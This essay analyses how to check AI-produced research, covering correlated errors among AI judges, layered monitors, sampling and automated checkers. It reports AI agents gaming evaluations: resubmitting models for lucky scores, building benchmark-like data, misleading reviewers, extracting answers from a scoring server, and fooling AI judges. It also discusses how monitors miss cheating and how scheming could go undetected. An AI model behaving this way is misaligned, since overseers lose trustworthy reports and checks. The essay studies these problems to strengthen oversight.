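*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one data set, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. Similar training may not explain all of the extra agreement, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and a few of the official answers may be mistaken. But models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

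An AI judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark them as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to grade answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model was more accurate. A panel of judges that excludes the model being graded can therefore still favour it if the panel includes its close relatives.

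When judges make correlated errors, a panel can provide much less evidence than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time.

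People also disagree about many of these questions, so it is debatable which answers are wrong. But Kohli found a similar lack of independence on a test where the panel was right about 93 per cent of the time, so ambiguous questions probably don't fully explain it. More sophisticated vote counting recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlation.

Forecasting errors can be even more strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 2.1 for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

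Mixing model families helps more than rewording the question. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels, found an error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Together, the 21 combinations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that mixing families reduces the correlation but does not remove the shared blind spot. It also tested probes, which are meant to detect errors from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

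Pooling objections works better than voting when one valid objection is enough. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewing systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all eleven together found 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the benefit came from using different systems.

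All eleven systems missed the remaining seven errors, all of them omissions, which shows a strong shared weakness. If the systems had missed errors independently, all eleven would have missed only about one error in 6,500. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors reported every measure and exclusion, and no system asked about it. Pooling also creates work for people, who have to check the systems' comments. The best system made 512, and Litvak did not measure how many were mistaken.

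### A pipeline with several layers

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a study that combined many of these checks. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Across all ten behaviours, the agents proposed 1,601 training methods, each with about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

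Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing the method, the data and why it expected the method to work. The system then froze the paper so the agent could not change the explanation to suit the result. One Claude monitor read the code and blocked methods that used test data or copied the outputs of a stronger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected any important mismatch. Approval applied only to the exact code reviewed, so an agent could not get approval for one program and run another.

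The agent then gave the trained model to a separate evaluator, which returned scores but no test questions. The operating system prevented the agent from reading the held-out data. This protected against a problem in Anthropic's April study, where agents had extracted answers from the scoring server.

The main score measured how far a method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. A rise from 50 to 80 per cent, for instance, closes 60 per cent of the gap. The evaluator took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not win by raising only one score. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

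The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap:

| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% |
| Deception | Saying something the model's other answers show it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
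| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

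Further tests supported these results. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-scoring method also outperformed the original on a held-out benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one AI model creates a scenario to elicit the unwanted behaviour and another grades the conversation. The trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. The gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted when the team applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

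After each run, another monitor searched the agents' full records for cheating. Claude Sonnet 5 gave each part of a record a suspicion score, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. They identified cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data made to resemble a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method.

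The earlier layers' contribution is harder to judge, because Chen and colleagues do not report how many proposals the code monitors rejected and did not plant forbidden methods to see how many the monitors would catch. The low rate of detected cheating could mean that the rules deterred it, that the agents rarely tried it, or that the monitors missed some of it.

### Where the layers overlap

Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, searched for cheating, and both conducted and graded the Petri audits. If Claude treats a questionable shortcut as normal research practice, the agent may take it without any sign in its reasoning that it is cheating, and the monitors may approve it for the same reason. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but says this may not hold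 for future models.

Checking a random sample of the 1,562 methods that the monitor did not flag could put an upper limit on that optimism. If a reviewer who recognised every cheat examined 120 of them and found none, Anthropic could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 39 cheats remained, and so that its monitor had caught at least half. The reviewer should not be another Claude model, because it might miss the same cheats as the monitor.

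Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmark both to evaluate methods and to select one. From the leading methods, they chose the one with the best held-out score to use in the Petri audits and on the larger models. They acknowledge that this makes the held-out benchmark a validation set for that choice and leaves Petri as the real test. The selection probably inflated the chosen method's score only slightly, since picking the best of three equally good methods on about 200 test questions would add up to about 3 percentage points. The finding that all ten top-scoring methods beat the original models does not depend on this selection.

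A bigger concern is how closely the held-out benchmarks resemble the ones the agents worked on. The held-out test for power seeking used different games from the same collection, and the one for privacy used a different regulation from the same benchmark. In a side experiment on prompt injection, agents tried to raise their score on only one benchmark. Their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark and 69 per cent on the main study's held-out benchmark, but it closed only 2 per cent on a third and made the model worse on a fourth. A checker who had used only the held-out benchmark would have accepted a method that failed on the other two.

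The capability test had a different weakness. It rejected a method only if the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the original and trained models did not overlap. With 200 questions, each interval extends about 6 or 7 points on either side of the score, so a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues write that the test "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

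The damage is clearer when the ten results are taken together, because all ten scores fell. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen by chance once in 1,024 times. That figure overstates the evidence, because the study used only five original models, and methods tested on the same model share any luck in its starting score. Even so, five independent falls would happen by chance only once in 32 times, and several of the falls were large, which makes chance even less likely.

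The evaluator could have detected many of these losses without asking more questions, by comparing the two models' answers to each question. Suppose the original model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly and the trained model answers 120. The confidence intervals overlap, so the method passes. But if 30 answers went from right to wrong and only 10 from wrong to right, chance would produce a difference that large less than 1 per cent of the time.

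The Petri audits also raise doubts about the highest scores. For deception, the original model had an average badness score of 7.5 out of 10. A method near the middle of the rankings reduced it to 5.4, while the winning method reduced it to 5.7. The difference could be chance, but the audit provides no evidence that moving from the middle of the rankings to the top made the model more honest. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two failures, so they could not determine whether progress had stopped or merely slowed.

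In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The Petri score had been an independent check for the smaller models, but here it was the agent's target, so it could not independently confirm the result.

### Choosing and ordering the checks

When every claim must pass every check, it is usually cheapest to start with checks that reject many claims at little cost. Suppose searching the logs costs $5 and rejects 20 per cent of reports, while retraining the model costs $500 and rejects 40 per cent. Searching the logs first costs an average of $405 per report, because only 80 per cent of reports go on to retraining. Retraining first costs an average of $503. The same reports pass in either order, so searching the logs first saves the company almost a fifth of the cost.

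Some checks have to happen at a particular time, whatever they cost. The producer has to commit to a written prediction before the experiment, and a secret test should come last, when the producer can no longer revise the method.

The best check to add is often the one that finds the most errors the existing checks miss. In Litvak's study, the general-purpose models together found 91 errors. Two commercial tools brought the total to 93, and running one of them, Refine.ink, on the ten papers cost about $500. The extra errors cost at least $250 each. That would be too much for a paper that cost $15 to produce, but cheap if a company were about to use the paper to decide how to train its next large model.

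A narrow check can contribute more than a broad one. In one of Chen and colleagues' larger experiments, agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harm in a 32-billion-parameter model. A model can easily look safe by refusing harmless requests, so the team added a test for such refusals. Of the 73 versions that failed any test, 63 failed only this one. Without this test, the winner would have had a safety score of 48 instead of 22, mainly from refusing harmless requests.

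Changing the kind of check is usually better than changing only the model that performs it. Checking papers against a list of required disclosures might have caught several of the omissions that all of Litvak's reviewers missed, because the list specifies what a paper should contain. A proof assistant, a laboratory measurement or a person working without AI would each have different weaknesses. A human reviewer who asks the producer's model to explain the difficult parts may lose some of that advantage.

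The principal can also encourage diversity by paying each checker more for errors that few others find. Suppose it offers $20 for each error, split equally among the checkers who find it. Ten copies of one model that all find the same error earn $2 each, while a different checker that finds another error alone earns $20. As with Truebit's jackpots, however, the principal has to guard against one checker registering under several names.

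## When there is more output than people can check

Suppose a company owns 10,000 papers that AI agents wrote for $15 each, or $150,000 in total. An expert could check any one of them, but checking them all would cost $3.65 million at $365 each, the average that ten economics journals paid to rerun a study. Software developers have the same problem. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) states that AI systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. No expert will read most of the 10,000 papers, so the company has to decide which ones to check and what to believe about the rest.

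### What a random sample can establish

If a share r of the papers contain an error and the company draws n of them at random, the chance that all n are sound is (1 − r)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one paper with an error, the company needs to check about 3/r papers, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − r) is about −r when r is small. At an error rate of 2 per cent, that means checking 150 papers, which would cost about $55,000. The company would need to check almost the same number of papers whether it had 10,000 or a million.

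If all 150 sampled papers are sound, the company can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 2 per cent of the batch is wrong. Up to 200 papers could still be faulty, and the company would not know which. If the sample contains three errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 per cent. Correcting those three would leave about 197 others. The company can therefore use a random sample to decide whether to buy more of the agents' work, but it learns little about whether any particular unread paper is right.

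The 3/r rule holds only if the expert recognises every error. If the expert finds only a share d of them, the company has to check about 3/(rd) papers. The human-only teams in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment found roughly 22 per cent of the known errors, and at that rate the company would need to check about 680 papers instead of 150. To have a good chance of encountering an error that affects only one paper in 10,000, the company would have to check 30,000 papers, three times as many as it has.

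Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes The Economist on a check by Refine, which makes one of the commercial tools that Litvak tested. Refine drew a random sample of 100 papers accepted by five leading economics journals in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models and a human reviewer examined the papers and found at least one grave error in one paper in ten. Because the sample was random, the result can be applied to all the papers these journals accepted in that period, but with only 100 papers the true share could be from about 5 to 18 per cent. The estimate also depends on how many grave errors the reviewers missed or wrongly reported.

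### Checking by stakes

Random sampling ignores how much depends on each paper. Suppose each of 1,000 papers has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. Ten of the papers will each guide a decision that loses $1 million if the paper is wrong, while a mistake in any of the other 990 costs $1,000. If the company checks nothing, it can expect to lose about $220,000. If it can afford 100 perfect checks, choosing papers at random would save a tenth of that loss on average, or about $22,000. Checking the ten important papers and any 90 others would save about $202,000.

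But a producer that knows the rule can get around it. If the company checks only papers that affect more than $100,000 of spending, the producer can split a $500,000 claim into six smaller ones. It can also move the weakest part of an argument into a supporting paper that seems unimportant. In the four-point example, this paper might be a technical note on how the agent collected its training data. Training could also unintentionally teach an AI agent to do these things.

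To prevent this, the company can check all ten important papers and draw the other 90 at random from the remaining 990. Every paper then has at least a 9 per cent chance of being checked, which also helps to deter overclaiming. To estimate the total number of errors, the company has to count each of the 90 papers as 11. If it finds one error among the ten important papers and two among the 90, it should estimate that about 23 of the 1,000 papers are wrong. Applying the 3 per cent error rate among the checked papers to the whole batch would give 30.

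The stakes can also change after the first check. A paper that nobody cared about in March may support a major decision in October. To handle this, the company can postpone many checks until somebody wants to use a paper, provided nobody can use it before the check is complete.

Experts also choose what to check by instinct. *The New Age of Academic Fraud* (Koyama, 2026) describes a submission to the journal *Explorations in Economic History* about the 1918 elections in the Ottoman Empire. No such elections took place, which Koyama began to suspect as he was about to send the paper to referees. He then asked Claude to look at it, and Claude pointed out that every regression controlled for distance to Petrograd and Moscow. The authors had apparently taken an analysis of Russia's 1917 elections and changed the country. They would have found it hard to predict Koyama's suspicion, which is an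 advantage over a fixed rule. But nobody knows how many fabricated papers fail to arouse suspicion, so a journal that relies on instinct still needs to check a random sample to find out.

### Automated checkers

Software is now cheap enough to run on every paper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) had a project in which AI systems wrote 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026 about the effects of taxes, laws and other policies. Checking them all by hand would have cost too much, so in *Verifying the Verifiers* they set out to measure how well AI models could do it.

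Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott began with a codebook called CRED, which classifies the errors that a paper can contain. For example, a paper might claim to have downloaded census data, used a particular kind of regression and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A good checker should report any of these claims that are false. They then measured recall, the share of known errors that a checker finds, for 80 combinations of models and settings. In early 2025, the first reasoning models found about 30 per cent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 per cent.

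The lowest price of finding half of the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. Combinations of several models, mostly ones that anyone can download, were especially good value.

The 99 per cent figure comes from papers with a single known error, and recall fell when a paper contained more than one. The models' stated confidence was also too unreliable to show which papers needed a human reader. The tests also do not measure how well a checker finds kinds of error that are missing from the codebook. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott studied precision, the share of reported errors that are real, by having an expert judge the reports. They used Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it, so the precision results and the 99 per cent recall come from different checkers.

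Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms as well as recall. They made three altered copies of each of 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. An AI agent inserted four errors into each copy, one each in the mathematics, numbers, citations and general argument. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a number that differs slightly between the abstract and the text, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. A program then checked that each change met the rules. Twelve reviewing systems read the altered copies and the originals.

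The best system in astrophysics found 71 per cent of the errors, and the best in machine learning found 81 per cent. Three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points, so "checked by AI" means little unless the reader knows which model was used. In astrophysics, citation errors were the hardest to find. Skepthical, a system that always retrieves the cited papers, found 47 per cent of them, and no other system found more than 27 per cent.

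Most systems had false-positive rates below 10 per cent on the original papers. These rates apply to individual objections, so the share of sound papers with at least one false alarm can be higher.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers are flawed, and a checker flags 99 per cent of the flawed papers and 10 per cent of the sound ones. It flags about 50 flawed papers and 95 sound ones, so only about a third of its 145 flags are correct. The table also shows results for a checker that raises fewer false alarms or misses more errors.

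| Recall | False-alarm rate | Papers flagged | Flagged papers that are flawed | Flawed papers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 145 | 34% | 0 or 1 |
| 99% | 2% | 69 | 72% | 0 or 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 120 | 21% | 25 |

The first checker is still very useful. Having people examine the 145 flagged papers at $365 each would cost about $53,000, compared with $365,000 for all 1,000. But people who find that two out of three flags are wrong may stop taking them seriously. If they mistakenly dismiss a fifth of the correct flags, ten flawed papers get through, about 20 times as many as the software missed. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of AI to check economic theory, calls this sorting of flags "itself a point of failure" and acknowledges that it was not measured.

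False alarms make up a larger share of flags when fewer papers are flawed. If 800 of the 1,000 papers were flawed, the same checker would flag 812, and 98 per cent of those flags would be right.

This helps in interpreting Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's check of their 1,000 papers. According to The Economist, their AI checker found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. If the checker looked for 60 kinds of error and wrongly reported each in 1 per cent of papers, it would flag 45 per cent of sound papers. Even with that many false alarms, if it caught 99 per cent of the papers with severe errors, more than 70 per cent of the papers would need to have one for it to flag 842. The conclusion that most of these papers are unreliable therefore does not require a very precise checker.

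The flags are harder to interpret for human-written papers. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used an AI system to rerun the data and code behind 4,452 articles in five leading economics journals. The system flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy may be a trivial difference, a mistake by the AI system or an error that changes the conclusion. A person who spent one working day on each flagged article would need about 14 years to check them all, so automated checking can produce more output than people can check.

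### Errors that survive earlier checks

A checker that finds 99 per cent of test errors may do much worse on finished work, because errors that one check misses are often harder for the next to find. If the producer has already run the same checker and fixed everything it reported, the principal may find nothing by running it again.

Test errors may also be too easy to find. In the benchmark of planted errors described earlier, Litvak had to replace the first set of errors because AI models found them too easily. The harder set came partly from deleting information, such as a sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. Litvak does not know how closely these errors resemble natural ones, or how common each kind is in real papers.

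Errors from real papers provide a partial test. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) collected errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged or that had led to a retraction. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 such errors in mathematics and computer science papers. With detailed instructions, the same model found 45 per cent of the mathematical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues had planted in astrophysics papers. These results give no sign that natural errors are harder to find than planted ones, though the papers came from different fields. But somebody had already noticed all 29 natural errors, and the errors that nobody has noticed, which such a collection cannot include, may well be harder to find.

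False-alarm rates on planted faults may not carry over to real papers either. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool that found 67 of 68 planted faults in citations and cross-references with no false alarms. When it ran all its checks on 27 real papers, it reported 1,755 problems, or 65 per paper, and many were false. Most came from failed attempts to look up references by title, a check that the planted faults had not tested.

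One way to create test errors that are harder to catch is to slightly damage correct work. *Veritas* (2026) uses this method to check the automatic tests that score AI agents. In 36 of 106 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the official tests gave full marks to a correct solution after one piece of its code was removed. Across the six benchmarks examined, the scoring programs were more often too lenient than too strict.

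The principal can also estimate recall on its own papers by having experts examine a random sample of those that the checker passed. In the example of 1,000 papers, suppose experts confirm that 49 of the 145 flagged papers are flawed. They then examine 150 of the 855 that passed and find three flawed ones, which suggests that about 17 flawed papers passed. The checker's recall would be 49 out of 66, or 74 per cent, instead of the advertised 99. Three flawed papers are too few for a precise estimate, and true recall could be anywhere from about 50 to 93 per cent. The sample is still useful because it comes from the principal's own papers, which a benchmark does not cover.

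The principal has to repeat the measurement if the producer can see the checker's verdicts. By the 3/r rule, if each rewrite of a flawed paper has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 300 rewrites will pass. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checkers for robots, explains that a checker's errors tend to average out when it chooses among work produced without access to its scores. But when a system searches or trains for high scores, one rare kind of mistake can make the scores useless. *Checking the Checkers* therefore recommends measuring a checker's errors on the model's own outputs as training proceeds.

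### AI systems that replicate papers

An AI system can also repeat an experiment, which may reveal errors that can't be seen in the text. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues created Replica, a set of 310 tasks based on 100 well-known papers in machine learning and its scientific applications. For each task, they removed one results figure from a paper and asked an agent to reproduce it within 60 minutes. If the original experiment was too large, the agent had to design a smaller one that tested the same claim.

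A GPT-5.5 judge scored each attempt using the original figure, the agent's code and its trace. The judge gave equal weight to how closely the new figure matched the original, how well the new figure supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether the agent acted honestly. Twenty researchers also ranked attempts, and Falck and colleagues report that the judge agreed with them.

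They then used the judge's scores to train Faraday, a fairly small model that writes coding instructions for GPT-5.5. The judge rated Faraday above Claude Opus 4.8 and above GPT-5.5 working alone on 60 per cent of the tasks in fields that Faraday had not trained on. The researchers also rated Faraday higher in cases where the judge had, which makes it less likely that Faraday had merely learned how to get high scores from the judge.

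The scoring system is less suitable for training a checker because two of its five criteria reward agreement with the paper. If a paper's claim is false, an honest agent that does everything else perfectly may score only 0.6 out of 1, while an agent that finds a way to reproduce the false result may score higher. Falck and colleagues observed that Faraday tended to avoid shortcuts that would make its results look better, but their tasks do not measure how often it would correctly report that a claim is wrong. Before using such an agent as a checker, a principal should test it on papers whose results are known to be false, and reward it for reporting that they are false.

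A failed replication also does not show who made the mistake. According to The Economist, Benjamin Kohler and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Where the results differed, the AI and the original researchers were at fault about equally often, though with better models the researchers' share of the errors was larger. AI replication therefore reduces the number of papers that people need to examine, but they still have to investigate each disagreement.

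### An anonymous audit

In late October 2026, an anonymous author published an AI audit of 138 papers, many about inequality and taxing the rich, by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman and their co-authors. The audit, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, lists 2,035 problems and describes 147 as serious enough to change a headline number. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra examined each paper separately. A third agent tried to refute their findings and discarded those that did not hold up. It also looked for problems both had missed and graded the rest by seriousness.

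Cowen (2026), in a blog post, called the survey "both extensive and thorough" and said that the economists' work needed "a radical revaluation". Some of the findings are specific enough for a reader to check against the papers, regardless of who wrote the audit. For example, one paper estimates that a minimum tax on very wealthy British households would raise £10 billion. According to the audit, the paper assumes that everyone worth over £100 million already pays income tax equal to 0.2 per cent of their wealth, while the study it cites uses 1.2 per cent for those worth less than £1 billion. The audit's estimate using that study's figures is about £8 billion.

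Zucman called Cowen's promotion of the audit a hit job. He replied that researchers had scrutinised the work for years and that its code and data were public. In *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, Kelkar (2026) points out that the auditor had not shared any code or data. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. welcomes AI audits in general but argues that replications must themselves be replicable, and that the missing code and data are reason enough to ignore this one. Kelkar is more pessimistic and fears that cheap audits by opponents will produce an endless stream of accusations and replies.

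Pielke's rule seems too strict for a finding like the one about the British tax, which a reader can check directly. It is much more persuasive for the totals, because without the instructions and logs, nobody can tell how many of the 147 serious problems are false alarms, or whether the auditor tried several procedures and published the harshest result. But years of scrutiny do not show that the papers are free of errors. The articles in which Schwartz and colleagues found discrepancies had also been through peer review and had data and code available.

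The audit's most damaging statistic is that 97 per cent of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction overstate the paper's claim. This could be because the economists were biased, or because of how the errors were graded. The third agent graded problems by how far they undermined the paper's main claim. An error that makes the main result look too weak does not undermine it, so the grading may have kept many errors in the other direction out of the major and moderate categories.

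The number of problems is also hard to interpret without a comparison. The audit lists about 15 problems per paper, while Refine's review of randomly chosen papers from top journals found about 42. The audit found serious problems in 69 per cent of papers and Refine found grave errors in 10 per cent, but the two reviews used different procedures and standards. A fairer test would remove the authors' names and apply one published procedure to both the audited papers and papers by economists with opposing conclusions. The auditor could also plant some errors that overstate the results and others that understate them, to see whether the AI agents find both kinds equally often.

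### Choosing checks as reward design

When a principal uses automated checks to decide which papers deserve attention, it also affects what producers work on. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) calls this a "reward design problem". A principal cares about scientific quality but can observe only signs of it, such as whether a result holds up when someone changes the analysis. If the principal rewards those signs, producers will put more effort into them and less into valuable work that the checks do not measure, such as developing a better theory.

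Hullman distinguishes integrity filtering, which checks that a paper is what it claims to be, from epistemic filtering, which tries to judge its scientific value. Software is well suited to finding fake citations, plagiarism and results that the submitted code does not reproduce. Failing these checks reveals an obvious problem, though a paper that passes may still be worthless. Hullman objects when developers go further and use signs such as preregistration or successful replication to rank or reject papers. Even if software can detect these signs, they may not indicate good science.

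False results can pass replication, and real improvements can fail it. In one worked example based on psychology studies, Hullman found that an exact replication helped show whether an effect was large compared with the noise, but not whether the original study had the direction of the effect right. The value of a check therefore depends on the question the principal wants to answer.

Another proposal is to run every reasonable version of an analysis and count how many support the claim. If 80 of 100 versions do, that does not mean the claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, because somebody chose the versions and they are not a random sample. A producer could raise the percentage by adding versions that differ only slightly from a favourable one.

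Hullman asks anyone who proposes an automated check to state what it detects, what that is supposed to indicate, which decision it should affect and how it could mislead. They should also explain how producers are likely to respond. In the four-point example, the company might require a method to raise accuracy on four of five data sets before it pays for a larger trial. This check could mislead if all five use the same faulty scoring program. It could also lead agents to drop a method that produces a large gain on two data sets and none on the others, even if one of those two is the most similar to the company's own data.

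Baumann and colleagues, whom Hullman cites, found that authors could game AI peer review by having AI rewrite their papers. They call for a moratorium on AI peer review until tests show that authors cannot game it. Hullman replies that an AI reviewer that cannot be gamed is impossible, because no fixed set of measurable signs captures scientific quality. She is probably right about judgements of overall quality, but some checks are much harder to game than others. An author can rewrite an abstract in seconds, but getting a proof assistant to accept a false theorem requires a bug in the software.

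A principal can also watch for producers gaming a check after introducing it. Suppose the share of papers that pass an automated test of robustness rises from 60 to 90 per cent in six months, while experts who examine a random sample in depth still find that 55 per cent hold up. The producers have probably learned to pass the test without improving their research, and the principal should change what it rewards.

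## When people cannot judge the output

Even with unlimited money to have experts read all 10,000 papers, the company could not rely on them for questions that experts tend to get wrong. If 101 experts vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. Adding more experts makes the majority even less likely to be right.

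Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, depends on questions of this kind. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to judge whether the next, more capable generation is safe, and that generation then helps to assess its successor. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents that worked on it was scheming.

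### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that safety assessments require judgements that people make badly. Developers cannot test a possibly dangerous system by letting it do serious harm, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how much the results reveal about the real system. A whole field of experts can share a mistake for a long time, although it is unclear how often this happens. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying the problem by asking people questions that only specialists can answer, then comparing their answers with the specialists' to see how far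 they go wrong.

The next premise is that training makes the remaining errors harder to find, as with the 100 reports whose undetectable errors rose from 15 to about 27. Experiments with AI judges support this. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when an AI judge, which was not given the correct answers, marked their solutions correct. The table gives results on 200 held-out problems for a 0.5-billion-parameter model before and after 150 training steps.

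| Judge's size (parameters) | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, it ended at 32 per cent, so the training method alone does not explain the fall to 9. The judges accepted some very ordinary errors. In one, a slightly larger model worked through a problem correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. All three judges were larger than the model they judged, so a checker does not have to be weaker than the producer to be fooled. People may be harder to fool than these judges, but the experiment shows that the mechanism can operate without a clever producer or a hidden aim.

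Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model would then know it was being tested. Of their premises, this one has the least evidence. A strange mistake can be easier to notice than a familiar one if somebody looks in the right place, and reviewers can learn where agents tend to go wrong. The risk is greatest just after a new model appears, when nobody has studied its mistakes.

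The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. Ten papers may all wrongly conclude that a system is safe because they assume the same theory of how models behave. This premise is the best supported of all, because errors are highly correlated among AI models. Bowkis and colleagues point out that choosing a few key papers does not solve the problem, because somebody then has to trust the agent that chose them.

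Finally, people may not get a safe chance to learn from failure. In science, later experiments usually expose poor judgement, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. With most AI research outputs, people can learn from failure safely. The company considering the four-point gain can try the new method on a medium-sized model, and if the experts were wrong, it loses some money and finds out why. Developers can also learn from harmless failures of weaker AI systems, though the lessons may not carry over to stronger ones.

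The argument therefore fully applies only when a failure would be both severe and hard to reverse. In those cases, it is a good reason not to rely on human approval, but it does not show how likely a disastrous mistake is.

### When the answer key is wrong

Experts can also be wrong about questions with definite answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each had a definite answer that was hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and computing tools, solved 49 at an average cost of less than $3.

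Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then consulted the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was correct in every such case.

When a system makes fewer mistakes than its answer key, most disagreements between them come from errors in the key. Suppose the key is wrong on 6 per cent of questions and the system on 2 per cent, and they rarely err on the same question. They will disagree on about 8 per cent of questions, and the key will be wrong in three-quarters of those cases. If an automatic grader always follows the key, about three-quarters of the answers it marks as errors will be correct. A developer who uses the key for training will reward the system for reproducing the specialists' mistakes.

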